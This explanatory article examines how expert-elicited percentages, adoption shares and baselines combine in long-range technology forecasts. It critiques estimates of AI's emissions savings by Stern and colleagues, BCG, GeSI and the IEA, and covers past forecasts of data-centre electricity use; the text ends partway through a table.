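# Expert-interview percentages in long-range technology forecasts, compared with estimates from measurements and resource models

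## How interviewed experts' percentages become a forecast

A long-range technology forecast is an estimate, made years or decades ahead, of how much a technology will change some quantity, such as the price of electricity, the hours a programming job takes or a country's greenhouse gas emissions. When few people use the technology yet, there is little to measure, so forecasters often ask experts to estimate the change instead. An expert's estimate, given as a percentage, is an impact percentage. For example, an engineer might judge that route-planning software will cut a delivery fleet's fuel use by 15%.

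Elicitation means getting such numbers from people by interview, survey or workshop. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, describes it in the lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process". An analyst usually combines the experts' answers with other numbers, some at least as uncertain, to produce the forecast that reaches the public.

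### The calculation

The analyst starts with a baseline, the value the quantity would have without the technology. Next comes an adoption share, the fraction of cases in which people will be using the technology by the forecast date. The analyst multiplies both by the impact percentage, repeats the exercise for each sector, and adds up the results:

saving = baseline × adoption share × impact percentage

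An invented haulage sector would emit 10 units of greenhouse gas in the forecast year without the new software. Experts expect 40% of the sector to use the software and expect it to cut that part's emissions by 15%. The saving is 10 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.6 units, or 6% of the sector's emissions. If the experts were less sure, they might accept any adoption share from 20% to 60% and any emissions cut from 10% to 20%.

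| Case | Baseline | Adoption share | Impact percentage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Central | 10 | 40% | 15% | 0.6 |
| High | 10 | 60% | 20% | 1.2 |

Multiplying a threefold range by a twofold range gives a sixfold range, which a reader who sees only the headline 0.6 cannot know. The two inputs may well rise and fall together, since hauliers will buy more of the software if it works well. That would make the ends of the sixfold range more likely than if the inputs were independent.

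Published forecasts, including a prominent one of the emissions that AI could save by 2035, follow the same pattern with more terms. *Indirect Effects of the Digital Transformation on Environmental Sustainability* (Bieser and Hilty, 2018) describes the version in SMARTer 2030, a 2015 report from GeSI, the digital industry's sustainability association. For online health care, the baseline is the number of outpatient visits times the distance to hospital times the emissions per kilometre. The adoption share is the fraction of hospitals offering the service, and the impact percentage is the fall in visits. The last factor, one minus the rebound effect, allows for the extra demand that greater efficiency creates, such as patients seeing a doctor more often because they can do so from home. A 20% rebound would reduce the invented 0.6 to 0.48.

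Bieser and Hilty also tested how much the inputs matter. The consultancy Accenture had used the GeSI method to estimate that Switzerland would save 15.93 million tonnes in 2030, about a third of what the country emitted in 2015. Bieser and Hilty revised the assumptions using published research and got 3.98 million tonnes, with a pessimistic case of 1.00 and an optimistic one of 11.32. Most of the gap came from lower adoption shares and greater caution about crediting savings to digital technology. When they held adoption at its 2015 level, the expected saving fell to 1.11 million tonnes, so over 70% of their central figure depended on forecast growth in adoption. Their estimate is also a forecast, and where they found no adoption data they used comparable countries and indirect indicators.

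When experts disagree, analysts commonly average their answers, but Morgan generally prefers to show the range, and warns firmly against combining experts' probability distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model. Even if the model only multiplies its inputs, the result can depend on whether the analyst averages before or after running it. If one expert holds the low case in the table and another the high case, their forecasts are 0.2 and 1.2. Averaging those forecasts gives 0.7, while averaging the inputs first gives 0.6, and neither expert believes either number.

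### Per cent of what, and by when

If the engineer's 15% meant 15% of the whole sector's emissions, with adoption already included, the saving is 1.5 units, and an analyst who multiplies by the adoption share again will report 0.6. If the 15% applied only to adopters' emissions, an analyst who leaves out the adoption share will overstate the saving by a factor of 2.5.

The baseline matters just as much. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a mitigation potential in its glossary (*AR6 WGIII Annex I*) as the net emissions reduction an option can achieve "relative to specified emission baselines". If half the lorries will be electric by the forecast date, a 15% cut in fuel use saves far less than it would today. And if an official baseline already assumes better route planning, an analyst who adds the saving from route planning counts it twice.

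When a technical potential has a date attached, a headline saying it "could" be reached looks like a prediction. The IPCC defines technical potential as what physical limits and available technologies allow, sometimes taking social or economic barriers into account. Economic potential is the part of that for which the benefits to society exceed the costs. Neither is a prediction, because people often leave worthwhile options unused.

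The much-repeated claim that AI could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 has most of these gaps. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced it to a 2021 publication by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which gave no calculation and cited only BCG's experience with clients. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced it to the same source and found Google still using the figure in April 2025, in a policy roadmap aimed at the European Union. Experience with a client's factory is some evidence about other factories, but it cannot establish a global baseline or adoption share. Luccioni and colleagues write that a rigorous estimate would need a scenario without the technology, a systematic analysis of consequences, and an allowance for rebound. They take these requirements from existing standards, including the International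 Telecommunication Union's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2022), which also calls for deducting the technology's own emissions.

Estimates vary widely without shared rules. Ericsson's *Estimating the enabling potential of ICT* (information and communication technology) lists estimates from 1.3% of emissions, for the EU in 2010, to 22%, for the world in 2030. Place and date explain part of the spread, but the study that gave 22% also had a worst case of 3%.

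### Adding the sectors together

Adding percentage savings overstates the total when two technologies act on the same emissions. Suppose video consultations remove 30% of trips to hospital, and route planning cuts the fuel used per trip by 20%. Adding them gives 50%, but route planning saves fuel only on the remaining 70% of trips. Emissions therefore fall to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the baseline, a saving of 44%. The error grows with each measure added. GeSI and Accenture state that they correct for such overlaps, though Bieser and Hilty point to subtler ones that a static sum cannot capture, such as home working changing where and how people shop.

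Credit can also go to the wrong technology. GeSI attributed 1.77 billion tonnes of emissions savings from renewable energy to digital technology, on the grounds that grids with a lot of wind and solar power need it, but those grids also need turbines and panels. A forecast for turbines could include the same tonnes, and adding the two forecasts would count them twice. The total also depends on which uses of digital technology are included. GeSI chose uses likely to cut emissions and, apart from online shopping, left out those likely to raise them.

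### Errors in the experts' numbers

Experts' answers may be wrong even if the arithmetic is flawless. The best-documented fault is overconfidence, which means giving ranges so narrow that the true value falls outside them too often. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions using a "surprise index", the share of true values that fall outside ranges meant to miss only 2% of them, and reports that overconfidence was ubiquitous. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* surveyed experts and found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges they expected to be right 75% of the time.

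Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have already heard. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found that estimates from people given a high number and people given a low one differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is random, but the number an expert has heard before an interview is usually an earlier forecast, which is not random. To counter anchoring, Morgan asks for the best guess last. In one example, Morgan asks a colleague for the longest time a drive to the airport could take. The colleague says 45 minutes, remembers a trip that took 60, and settles on 65. Morgan then asks for the shortest time and for the odds of various times in between, before asking for any single best estimate.

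A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about existential risk, the median answer to one version was 5%. The median was about 1 in 15 million in another version, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different example probabilities. An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought that experts, who mostly had settled views, were less prone to it. That seems plausible, though it is a personal impression.

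The choice of interviewees affects the result. According to the review *Past speculations of the future*, an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s found that the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge. Knowing a subject well also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, specialists were generally no more accurate than trainees, and were more overconfident about studies they knew well. One proposed reason is that they focused on the details of each experiment and neglected how often experiments of that kind succeed. Experts sometimes know that they can't answer a question well, but the form doesn't let them say so. Participants in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of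 two flame retardants complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "I don't know".

Finally, experts and sponsors may have an interest in the answer. Google commissioned and co-wrote the later report that BCG presents in *How AI Can Speedup Climate Action*. Telecoms companies publish ratios of the emissions they help customers avoid to the emissions they cause. The figures that Bieser and Hilty collected for 2016 range from about 1 at Swisscom to 12 at Japan's NTT, although the companies' businesses are similar. Critics have sponsors too. Joshi found that only 26% of 154 claims about AI's climate benefits cited published academic research and that 36% cited nothing. CAAD, a coalition against climate disinformation, notes that it and other environmental groups commissioned this work. An interest does not show that a number is wrong, but it is a reason to look for the calculation,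 which is missing in BCG's case.

### Trials, trends and resource models

Forecasters can replace or check an expert's percentage with three kinds of evidence. The most direct is a trial. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to use the technology or do without it, and the difference between the groups gives a measured impact percentage. But small studies can overstate a technology's effect. Studies of smart electricity meters, which show households their consumption, have tended to find smaller savings in larger samples, according to work that Bieser and Hilty cite. A trial also measures only the current version of a technology, as used by the participants.

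Forecasters need a record of past measurements to extrapolate a trend. If a technology's cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern called a learning curve or Wright's law, they can project future costs by assuming the pattern continues. For AI, the record is often a series of scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test successive systems. The trend may change, and the record may not measure what matters. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in a methods chapter for the OECD that the organisation turned to expert judgement of AI partly because benchmarks tend to cover narrow tasks and often don't allow researchers to compare AI with people.

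A resource model builds a forecast from counted physical inputs, such as chips, electricity or computing power. One estimate that Joshi cites, based on the number of specialised hardware units in use, put the power demand of AI systems in 2024 at 7 to 12 gigawatts. A forecaster can use such a count to estimate the limits of what is physically possible, but it is much less useful for predicting what people will gain from using the machines.

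A measured anchor is an observed result on which a forecaster bases a forecast. It is unrelated to the anchoring of interviewees.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the forecast date has passed, the simplest score is the forecast's distance from the outcome. If the saving was forecast at 0.6 and turns out to be 0.3, the forecast was 0.3 too high, or double the actual value. Ratios are often more informative over long periods, when quantities can change tenfold. For a yes-or-no event, forecasters commonly square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09.

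The other test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and results. Ranges that an expert calls 90% certain should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Because about one in ten should miss, a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, and testing it takes many questions. Some researchers therefore test experts on questions with known answers and give the better performers more weight. Calibration alone is not enough, because an expert can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful.

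Forecast savings are hard to check because records cover what the haulage sector emitted, not what it would have emitted without the software. The adoption share can be checked against sales or surveys, but checking the impact percentage requires a comparison group, such as a trial provides. An estimate of technical potential cannot be checked against the outcome at all, because any shortfall can be attributed to people not using the potential.

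### Why ask experts at all

Expert judgement is sometimes the only source available, because a new technology has no cost record and nobody can run a trial of something that does not exist yet. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Experts can also know about a coming break with the past. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* notes that experts can allow for policy changes that an extended trend would miss, and that their judgement is especially useful in developing countries, where past data are usually poor. Even when experts are flawed, laypeople may be worse. In the COVID-19 survey, laypeople were less accurate and more overconfident than the experts, including those who scored well on a numeracy test.

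In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan restricts the method to cases where the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision, and rejects it as a cheap substitute for research. Morgan also requires that some people have predictive expertise on the question, which is more doubtful the more the answer depends on individual and social behaviour. This requirement bears directly on the multiplication, because the two percentages call for different expertise. An engineer who has spent a career on lorries has some basis for an impact percentage, but it is much less clear who would be an expert on how many haulage firms will buy the software by 2035, since that depends on prices, habits and rivals.

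## Emissions that AI could save by 2035

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They studied electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together emitted 27.2 billion tonnes in 2023, about half the world's total. The saving would be 12% to 20% of these sectors' 2023 emissions. Nicholas Stern is a climate economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), and six of the article's eight authors work at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy.

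Nobody can score the estimate before 2035, but readers can check its inputs now, and some are much better than others.

### From ratings to adoption shares

Stern and colleagues assume that the market share of a new technology follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They built a curve for each sector from historical data on similar technologies. They then had to decide how far along its curve each technology would be in 2035, with and without AI.

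A technology's market share is estimated from ratings of three conditions. Affordability is its cost relative to the alternatives, attractiveness covers performance and convenience, and accessibility covers distribution, supply and fit with existing systems. Each condition gets one of five colours, from dark red (−2) to dark green (2), and a weighted sum of the three gives a "maturity score". Each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings has a score, which is matched to a market share on the sector's curve.

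An invented plant-based cheese shows how this works. Let the weights be 0.5 for affordability, 0.3 for attractiveness and 0.2 for accessibility, and let the curve be:

adoption share = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (score − 1)))

| Scenario | Affordability | Attractiveness | Accessibility | Score | Adoption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 10% |
| AI improves the taste | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 27% |
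| AI also lowers the price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% |

In the last row, raising the affordability rating by one colour adds 23 percentage points to the cheese's market share. On the steep part of an S-curve, slight disagreements about a rating lead to large differences in estimated adoption.

The results also depend on the weights, which are based partly on expert opinion. Stern and colleagues turned the 2023 ratings into scores and searched for suitable weights with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The search produced a set of acceptable weightings, and in each sector they chose the one that gave the most weight to the condition experts considered most important. For power that was affordability, because investors in new plants care most about the lifetime cost of the electricity. If the cheese's weights for affordability and attractiveness were swapped, better taste would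 raise its share from 7% to 35%, a gain of 28 points instead of 17.

The shape of the curve is based on measured historical data, but those data contain no information about how many colours AI will move a rating. That number comes from the authors' assumptions about what AI will achieve.

### Who the experts were

Stern and colleagues thank 21 named experts for "valuable contributions and insightful feedback". Twelve of them work at Systemiq. Two, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, are senior figures at Google. Three work at the Good Food Institute (GFI), which promotes alternatives to meat and dairy, and one founded Meatable, a cultivated-meat company. The remaining three work on land use, transport and climate policy.

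The article does not say whether these people's opinions decided the weights or what questions anyone answered, and it refers readers to a technical annex for the procedure. The authors declare no competing interests. Systemiq's ties to the alternative-protein movement have since become closer. GFI's European arm commissioned Systemiq's report *Seizing the economic opportunity of alternative proteins in Europe* (Andreoli, van Doorn and Simons, 2026). People who promote a product may well know the most about it, but they are also the most likely to rate its prospects highly, and the prospects of alternative proteins matter more than anything else in this estimate.

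### The sum by sector

All figures are in billions of tonnes a year.

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | Saving in 2035, low | Saving in 2035, high | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Light road vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 27.2 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

Meat and dairy account for 2.1 billion tonnes of the 2.2-billion-tonne difference between the low and high totals. Without AI, alternative proteins reach 8–14% of the market by 2035. In what the authors call an ambitious scenario, AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, and the share rises to 18–33%, saving 0.9 to 1.6 billion tonnes. In a highly ambitious scenario, AI also makes alternative proteins as cheap as meat and dairy in every product category, and the share rises to 27–50%, saving 1.7 to 3.0 billion tonnes.

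The headline range runs from the bottom of the ambitious scenario to the top of the highly ambitious one, so its lower end is not a pessimistic case. If AI did not change what people eat, the total saving would be 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes, well below the published minimum.

The published savings are roughly what one would get by assuming that alternative proteins cause almost no emissions, unless the sector's emissions grow considerably by 2035. In the low case, 10 extra percentage points of market share save 0.9 billion tonnes, and in the high case, 36 points save 3.0 billion. Each point therefore saves 0.08 to 0.09 billion tonnes, or about 1% of what meat and dairy emitted in 2023.

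*What is AI's role in the climate transition* (Romani, 2025), a summary of the work for the World Economic Forum, changes the range to "approximately 3-6" billion tonnes and says AI could "replace up to 50% of meat and dairy consumption". The 50% is the total market share in the most favourable case, and up to 14 percentage points of it would come without AI.

In the vehicle sector, most of the saving (0.4 billion tonnes) comes from AI-assisted car sharing, which reduces the distance driven. Another 0.2 billion tonnes comes from electric vehicles, whose adoption AI raises by 25 to 28 percentage points by finding cheaper battery materials and better sites for chargers. That saving is surprisingly small, since switching a quarter of all cars from petrol to emission-free electricity would save closer to 0.8 billion tonnes at 2023 levels. The rise in adoption may refer to new sales, which take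 years to change the cars on the road, or the electricity for charging may still cause substantial emissions.

### The 20% gain in wind and solar output

Stern and colleagues give a single figure for the saving from power, 1.8 billion tonnes, rather than a range. It makes up more than half of the low total. They expect AI to have little effect on how many wind turbines and solar panels people install, because these are already cheap and attractive. The saving comes from getting more electricity out of each one. In their model, AI raises the load factor "by up to 20%". The load factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. If the 20% is relative, a wind farm's load factor would rise from 30% to 36%.

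"Up to 20%" is a maximum, so a range of smaller savings would be natural. The authors cite a 2023 document by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, as the source of the figure. They list it as "Paper on WIND POWER Efficiency from AI", which is too vague to identify a publication and does not mention solar power. LSE's announcement then presented the 20% as one of the authors' findings.

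NREL has published several studies of wake steering, in which operators turn the front turbines slightly out of the wind so that the slow, disturbed air behind them misses the next row. According to SciTechDaily, one study predicted that wake steering would raise annual production at US wind plants by 0.8%. Another, *Machine learning enables national assessment of wind plant controls*, modelled two million locations and found gains "upwards of 3%".

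The NREL result closest to 20% concerns land. *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Wind Plant Optimization for Nationwide Evaluation of Land Use* (2024) estimates that designing wind farms around wake steering could reduce the land they need by 18% on average, and by 2% to 34% at individual sites. (NREL's announcement, *NREL's Artificial Intelligence Work Reveals Benefits to Wind Industry* (Hicks, 2024), gives the figure as "as much as 60%".) Using 18% less land for the same output means about 22% more electricity per hectare, but the load factor measures output per turbine, which need not change. Nothing shows that Stern and colleagues substituted one measure for the other, and they may have had another paper in mind.

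A genuine 20% appears elsewhere in their article, where they credit Google DeepMind with raising the economic value of wind energy by that much. *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* (Elkin and Witherspoon, 2019) describes how DeepMind and Google applied machine learning to 700 megawatts of wind farms in the central United States. The system predicted output 36 hours ahead and recommended how much electricity to promise the grid for each hour of the next day. Electricity promised in advance is often worth more, and the value rose by roughly 20% compared with making no advance promises. That figure therefore includes whatever an ordinary forecast would have gained. A wind farm can also increase the value of its electricity without producing any more of it.

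Better forecasting can still increase the output that reaches customers, because operators sometimes turn wind and solar plants down when the grid cannot use their power. The possible gain depends on how much power is wasted. To get 20% more electricity this way alone, a grid would have to be wasting a sixth of what its wind and solar plants could produce. NREL's 3% comes from a calculation that other researchers can inspect, but it is not a limit on everything AI could do, since AI might also add something through better maintenance and control.

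If the model applied the full 20% gain in load factor, and savings are proportional to that gain, a 3% gain would save about 0.3 billion tonnes instead of 1.8 billion. The total for the three sectors would then be 1.7 to 3.9 billion tonnes.

### What the estimate leaves out

Stern and colleagues use scenarios of electricity demand to project that all AI use would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions through data centres in 2035. Subtracting these from their estimated savings leaves a net saving of 1.6 to 5.0 billion tonnes. With a 3% gain in load factor, the net saving would be 0.1 to 3.5 billion tonnes, and at the lower end AI's benefits would no longer clearly exceed its emissions.

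The paper does not account for rebound effects. For example, cheap shared cars could attract people who would otherwise take a bus. It also omits AI's effects on high-emission industries. Joshi notes that fossil fuel companies use AI to streamline exploration and extract more.

The authors think the total is more likely to be too low than too high, because it covers only three sectors and excludes the way progress in one sector can speed up another, future improvements in AI, and AI's possible help with investment and policy. They add that some rebound effects could be beneficial, for example if the energy saved were used to capture carbon. Savings in other sectors would raise the total, but they would not correct an overstated figure for power or food. The authors also give no reason to expect the beneficial rebounds to outweigh the harmful ones, which they call difficult to predict.

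Their baseline is also demanding, because it assumes that governments keep their announced climate pledges. Romani writes that markets alone are unlikely to direct AI toward climate action, so the estimate describes potential savings that depend on policy.

Outsiders cannot easily rerun the model because its data are "not openly available due to reasons of sensitivity". Systemiq holds the data and releases them on reasonable request. Stern and colleagues criticise earlier industry estimates partly because the producers did not fully disclose their methods.

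### Earlier industry forecasts

In its 2015 report SMARTer 2030, GeSI forecast that digital technology could save about 12 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030, a fifth of the world's total. Unlike Stern and colleagues, GeSI deducted a rebound effect. But both forecasts are very sensitive to how widely the technology is adopted, as Bieser and Hilty found when they revised GeSI's Swiss figures.

The claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% began with BCG's experience with clients. In BCG's original 2021 article, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, Degot, Duranton and colleagues applied those percentages to the world's 53 billion tonnes of emissions and estimated savings of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied to all emissions". In the general calculation, this is an adoption share of 100%. They gave no date by which this would happen.

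The article describes two clients, and neither cut its emissions by as much as 5%. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. Degot and colleagues explain that this company was already efficient and estimate that the whole industry could save 5% to 10%, but they don't show the calculation. The other client, a large European oil and gas company, saved 1% to 1.5%, which Degot and colleagues put at 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. Those figures imply total emissions of about 360,000 tonnes, so the percentage presumably refers to a single site rather than the whole company.

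Two years later, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), BCG's report with Google, added a deadline to the figure. It described the 2021 article as a study that estimated "currently proven" uses of AI could reduce emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Dannouni and colleagues interviewed climate and AI experts for the report but relied on the earlier article for this number. They added that the saving would provide roughly 10% to 20% of the cut needed by 2030 on the way to net zero.

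Dannouni and colleagues supported the figure with two other sources. A study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC had estimated that using AI in four sectors would cut emissions by 4%. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, companies that had used AI for climate purposes reported cuts of 11.3% to 14.3%, depending on the sector. Their executives expected AI to cut overall emissions by 15.9% within three to five years. These companies had chosen to invest in AI and were reporting on their own success, so their answers are a poor guide to what other companies would achieve.

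Matias and Brandt announced the claim in *Accelerating climate action with AI* (2023), published on Google's blog that November, shortly before the COP28 climate summit. In December, BCG's global chair repeated it in *Fortune* while urging policymakers to support AI (BCG, 2023). Google repeated it in its *2024 Environmental Report*. By then, Google's own emissions had risen 48% since 2019 (The Independent, *Google blames AI for growing emissions that threaten its climate goals*). The European policy roadmap mentioned earlier followed in April 2025.

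In a peer-reviewed paper, Stern and colleagues object that AI providers carried out both the Google–BCG and the Microsoft–PwC studies, but they describe the two as using surveys and computable general equilibrium modelling, which simulates a whole economy. Degot and colleagues mention neither method in support of the 5% to 10%.

BCG's range of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes is close to the 3.2 to 5.4 billion of Stern and colleagues, but any agreement between them is coincidental, and neither supports the other. BCG's range is a percentage of all emissions with no published calculation behind it, while more than half of the upper end of Stern and colleagues' range comes from people giving up meat and dairy.

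### Joshi's audit of 154 claims

The analyst Ketan Joshi examined the evidence for claims of this kind in a study for CAAD and other environmental groups, published in February 2026. In September and October 2025, Joshi went through eight prominent sources and recorded each statement that an AI application reduces emissions. Four came from Microsoft or its staff, two from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and one from Google, and the eighth was the article by Stern and colleagues. Joshi classified each claim by the type of AI and the type of evidence, using the strongest evidence when a claim had several references.

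About a quarter of the claims cited published academic research, and more than a third cited nothing. Another 29% cited companies' own publications. The remaining 8% cited news media, unpublished papers, or reports by institutions and campaign groups.

Joshi's other main result is that 150 of the 154 claims involved what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as systems that forecast wind or recognise objects in images. Only four involved consumer chatbots and similar tools, and Joshi found no example of such a tool producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Yet in scenarios by the energy company Schneider Electric, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. This weakens Stern and colleagues' comparison of AI's savings with its data-centre emissions, because if the savings come from small, specialised systems, society could have them without most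 of the new data centres.

The audit also has limits. Joshi counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions, so a minor saving in one building counts as much as a change to a whole power grid. The result for types of AI depends partly on definitions, because Joshi classed narrow generative systems, such as those that propose new chemical structures, as traditional. The protein-discovery systems in the food estimate would probably be classed the same way. A claim without a reference may still be true. Joshi also did not examine the models behind the global estimates, and misread one of the results. Stern and colleagues wrote that AI would bring the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path for reducing emissions, but Joshi reported this as a 36% cut in global emissions, which would be a much larger change.

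### Estimates from existing applications

The IEA, which advises governments on energy, took a more cautious approach in *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications would save about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or about 5% of energy-related emissions. The IEA left out food, which provides up to 3.0 billion tonnes of the estimate by Stern and colleagues. Their power and vehicle savings alone come to 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes, more than the IEA's total, which also includes savings in industry and buildings. With a 3% gain in load factor, power and vehicles would save only 0.8 to 0.9 billion tonnes.

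Estimates based on existing applications avoid guessing what AI will discover, but they still depend on how well the applications are expected to work and how many people are expected to adopt them. The IEA's conclusion was also conditional. In a presentation that Joshi quotes, the IEA said that the benefits would far outweigh the direct emissions "if we were to put in place the right conditions".

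Some of the IEA's examples rest on poor evidence. Joshi found many academic papers among the IEA's references, but traced the claim that AI can avoid up to 50% of wasted building materials to the website of a company that sells construction cost estimates. The website had no evidence for the claim. For a 5% fuel saving on a cruise line's ships, the IEA cited a website with no named authors. Joshi did not test how much the total depends on these examples, so they do not show that it is wrong.

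Reported savings from AI already in use are far smaller than any of these forecasts, and are usually estimates themselves. In its 2025 environmental report, Google linked its solar mapping tool to a reduction of 6 million tonnes in 2024. Joshi found from the footnotes that this figure included all the savings from the rooftop panels, even panels that people would have installed without the tool. Google did not report how much of the reduction was due to the tool.

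Google also estimates that the fuel-efficient routes in its maps saved 2.9 million tonnes between late 2021 and the end of 2023, or about 1.3 million a year. That estimate depends on assumptions about which route each driver would otherwise have taken. The smallest saving that Stern and colleagues expect from light vehicles in 2035 is nearly 400 times Google's annual figure, though Google's figure covers only one early feature.

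## Electricity use of data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including nearly all large AI systems. Counting these computers has worked much better for measuring past electricity use than for predicting future use, even though being able to count them ought to make electricity use easier to forecast than the emissions savings that Stern and colleagues set against it.

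### Counting servers

More than half of the electricity goes to servers, the computers that do the processing. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, give the formula that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, uses for each type of equipment. In simplified form it is:

electricity = number of servers × average power × 8,760 hours × overhead

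The overhead is the building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. An overhead of 1.5 means that cooling and electrical losses add 50% to the computing equipment's use.

Suppose a country buys 2 million servers a year and each lasts five years, so 10 million are running. A server draws 600 watts at full load and 200 watts when idle. At an average load of 50%, it draws 200 + 0.5 × 400 = 400 watts. Together the servers draw 4 gigawatts and use 35 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 53 TWh with the overhead. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power about 95,000 American homes for a year.

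If the servers last only four years, the total falls to 42 TWh. If they last five years but their average load is 25%, it falls to 39 TWh. With both changes, it falls to 32 TWh. Market researchers track sales, and anyone with a server and a meter can check its power draw. Lifetimes and loads are harder to find because companies rarely publish them.

### The 1999 claim about half of US electricity

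In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity. They put the figure at 13% with other computers and chip manufacturing included, and expected computing to need half the grid's electricity within a decade. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, the work behind the article was for the Greening Earth Society, which received funding from a coal industry association.

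Huber and Mills also multiplied a number of devices by the electricity each one used. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes them as saying that at least 100 million devices on the internet added up to 290 TWh. That is 2,900 kilowatt-hours per device, or about 330 watts continuously. But they gave each device's use only as "hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours per year", and at 290 kilowatt-hours each the total would have been 29 TWh.

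In December 1999, Jonathan Koomey, an energy analyst then at Berkeley Lab, and colleagues examined the assumptions in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*. Some of the estimates were more than ten times too high. Using measured data and more accurate assumptions cut the total to about an eighth, or roughly 1% of US electricity.

By 2008, data centres used about 1.8% of US electricity. That excludes computers in homes and offices, but they could not have raised the total to the 50% that Huber and Mills had forecast. Their forecast also came from a resource model, which failed because they had not measured the quantities they multiplied together.

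### Forecasting from internet traffic

*On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of the telecoms company Huawei, forecast electricity use by combining growth in data traffic with assumptions about the electricity needed per unit of traffic. In the middle scenario, data centres use 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5% of the world's electricity, according to IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Across the three scenarios, the share in 2030 ranges from 3% to 13%, up from 1% in 2010.

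Traffic through data centres was forecast to grow by about 25% a year, which multiplies it by 87 over 20 years. How much electricity use grows depends heavily on efficiency. Total use rises about 16-fold over that period if the electricity needed per unit of traffic falls by 8% a year, but stays constant if it falls by 20% a year.

Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues instead estimated data centres' worldwide electricity use from equipment in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They found that it rose only from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018 (Koomey, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, 2020). Traffic grew 11-fold in those eight years, or about 35% a year, faster than the 25% that Andrae and Edler assumed. Andrae and Edler were therefore wrong about efficiency, rather than too high on demand for computing, because electricity per unit of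 traffic fell by about 25% a year.

The number of physical servers rose by only 30%, although they did about six times as much work. Operators ran many jobs on each machine, and the servers became more efficient. The overhead for cooling and power losses also fell. A forecaster can see much of the combined effect of these changes in equipment sales figures, but would have to guess it from traffic data alone.

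Andrae has since lowered the predictions, but Data Center Dynamics found that people still often quote the old ones out of context. Estimates based on equipment counts also differ. *How much energy do data centers use?*, by a co-author of a review of 258 published estimates, states that only two research groups had credible global models. Their figures for 2020 were 196 and 400 TWh.

### Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection

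*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that American data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014 and would use 73 TWh in 2020. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that they used 176 TWh in 2023. The earlier projection ended in 2020, but extending its growth rate to 2023 gives about 74 TWh, less than half the later estimate.

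| Input | Assumption in 2016 | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers bought per year | Growth of 3% a year | About 3 million in 2016, over 6.5 million in 2022 |
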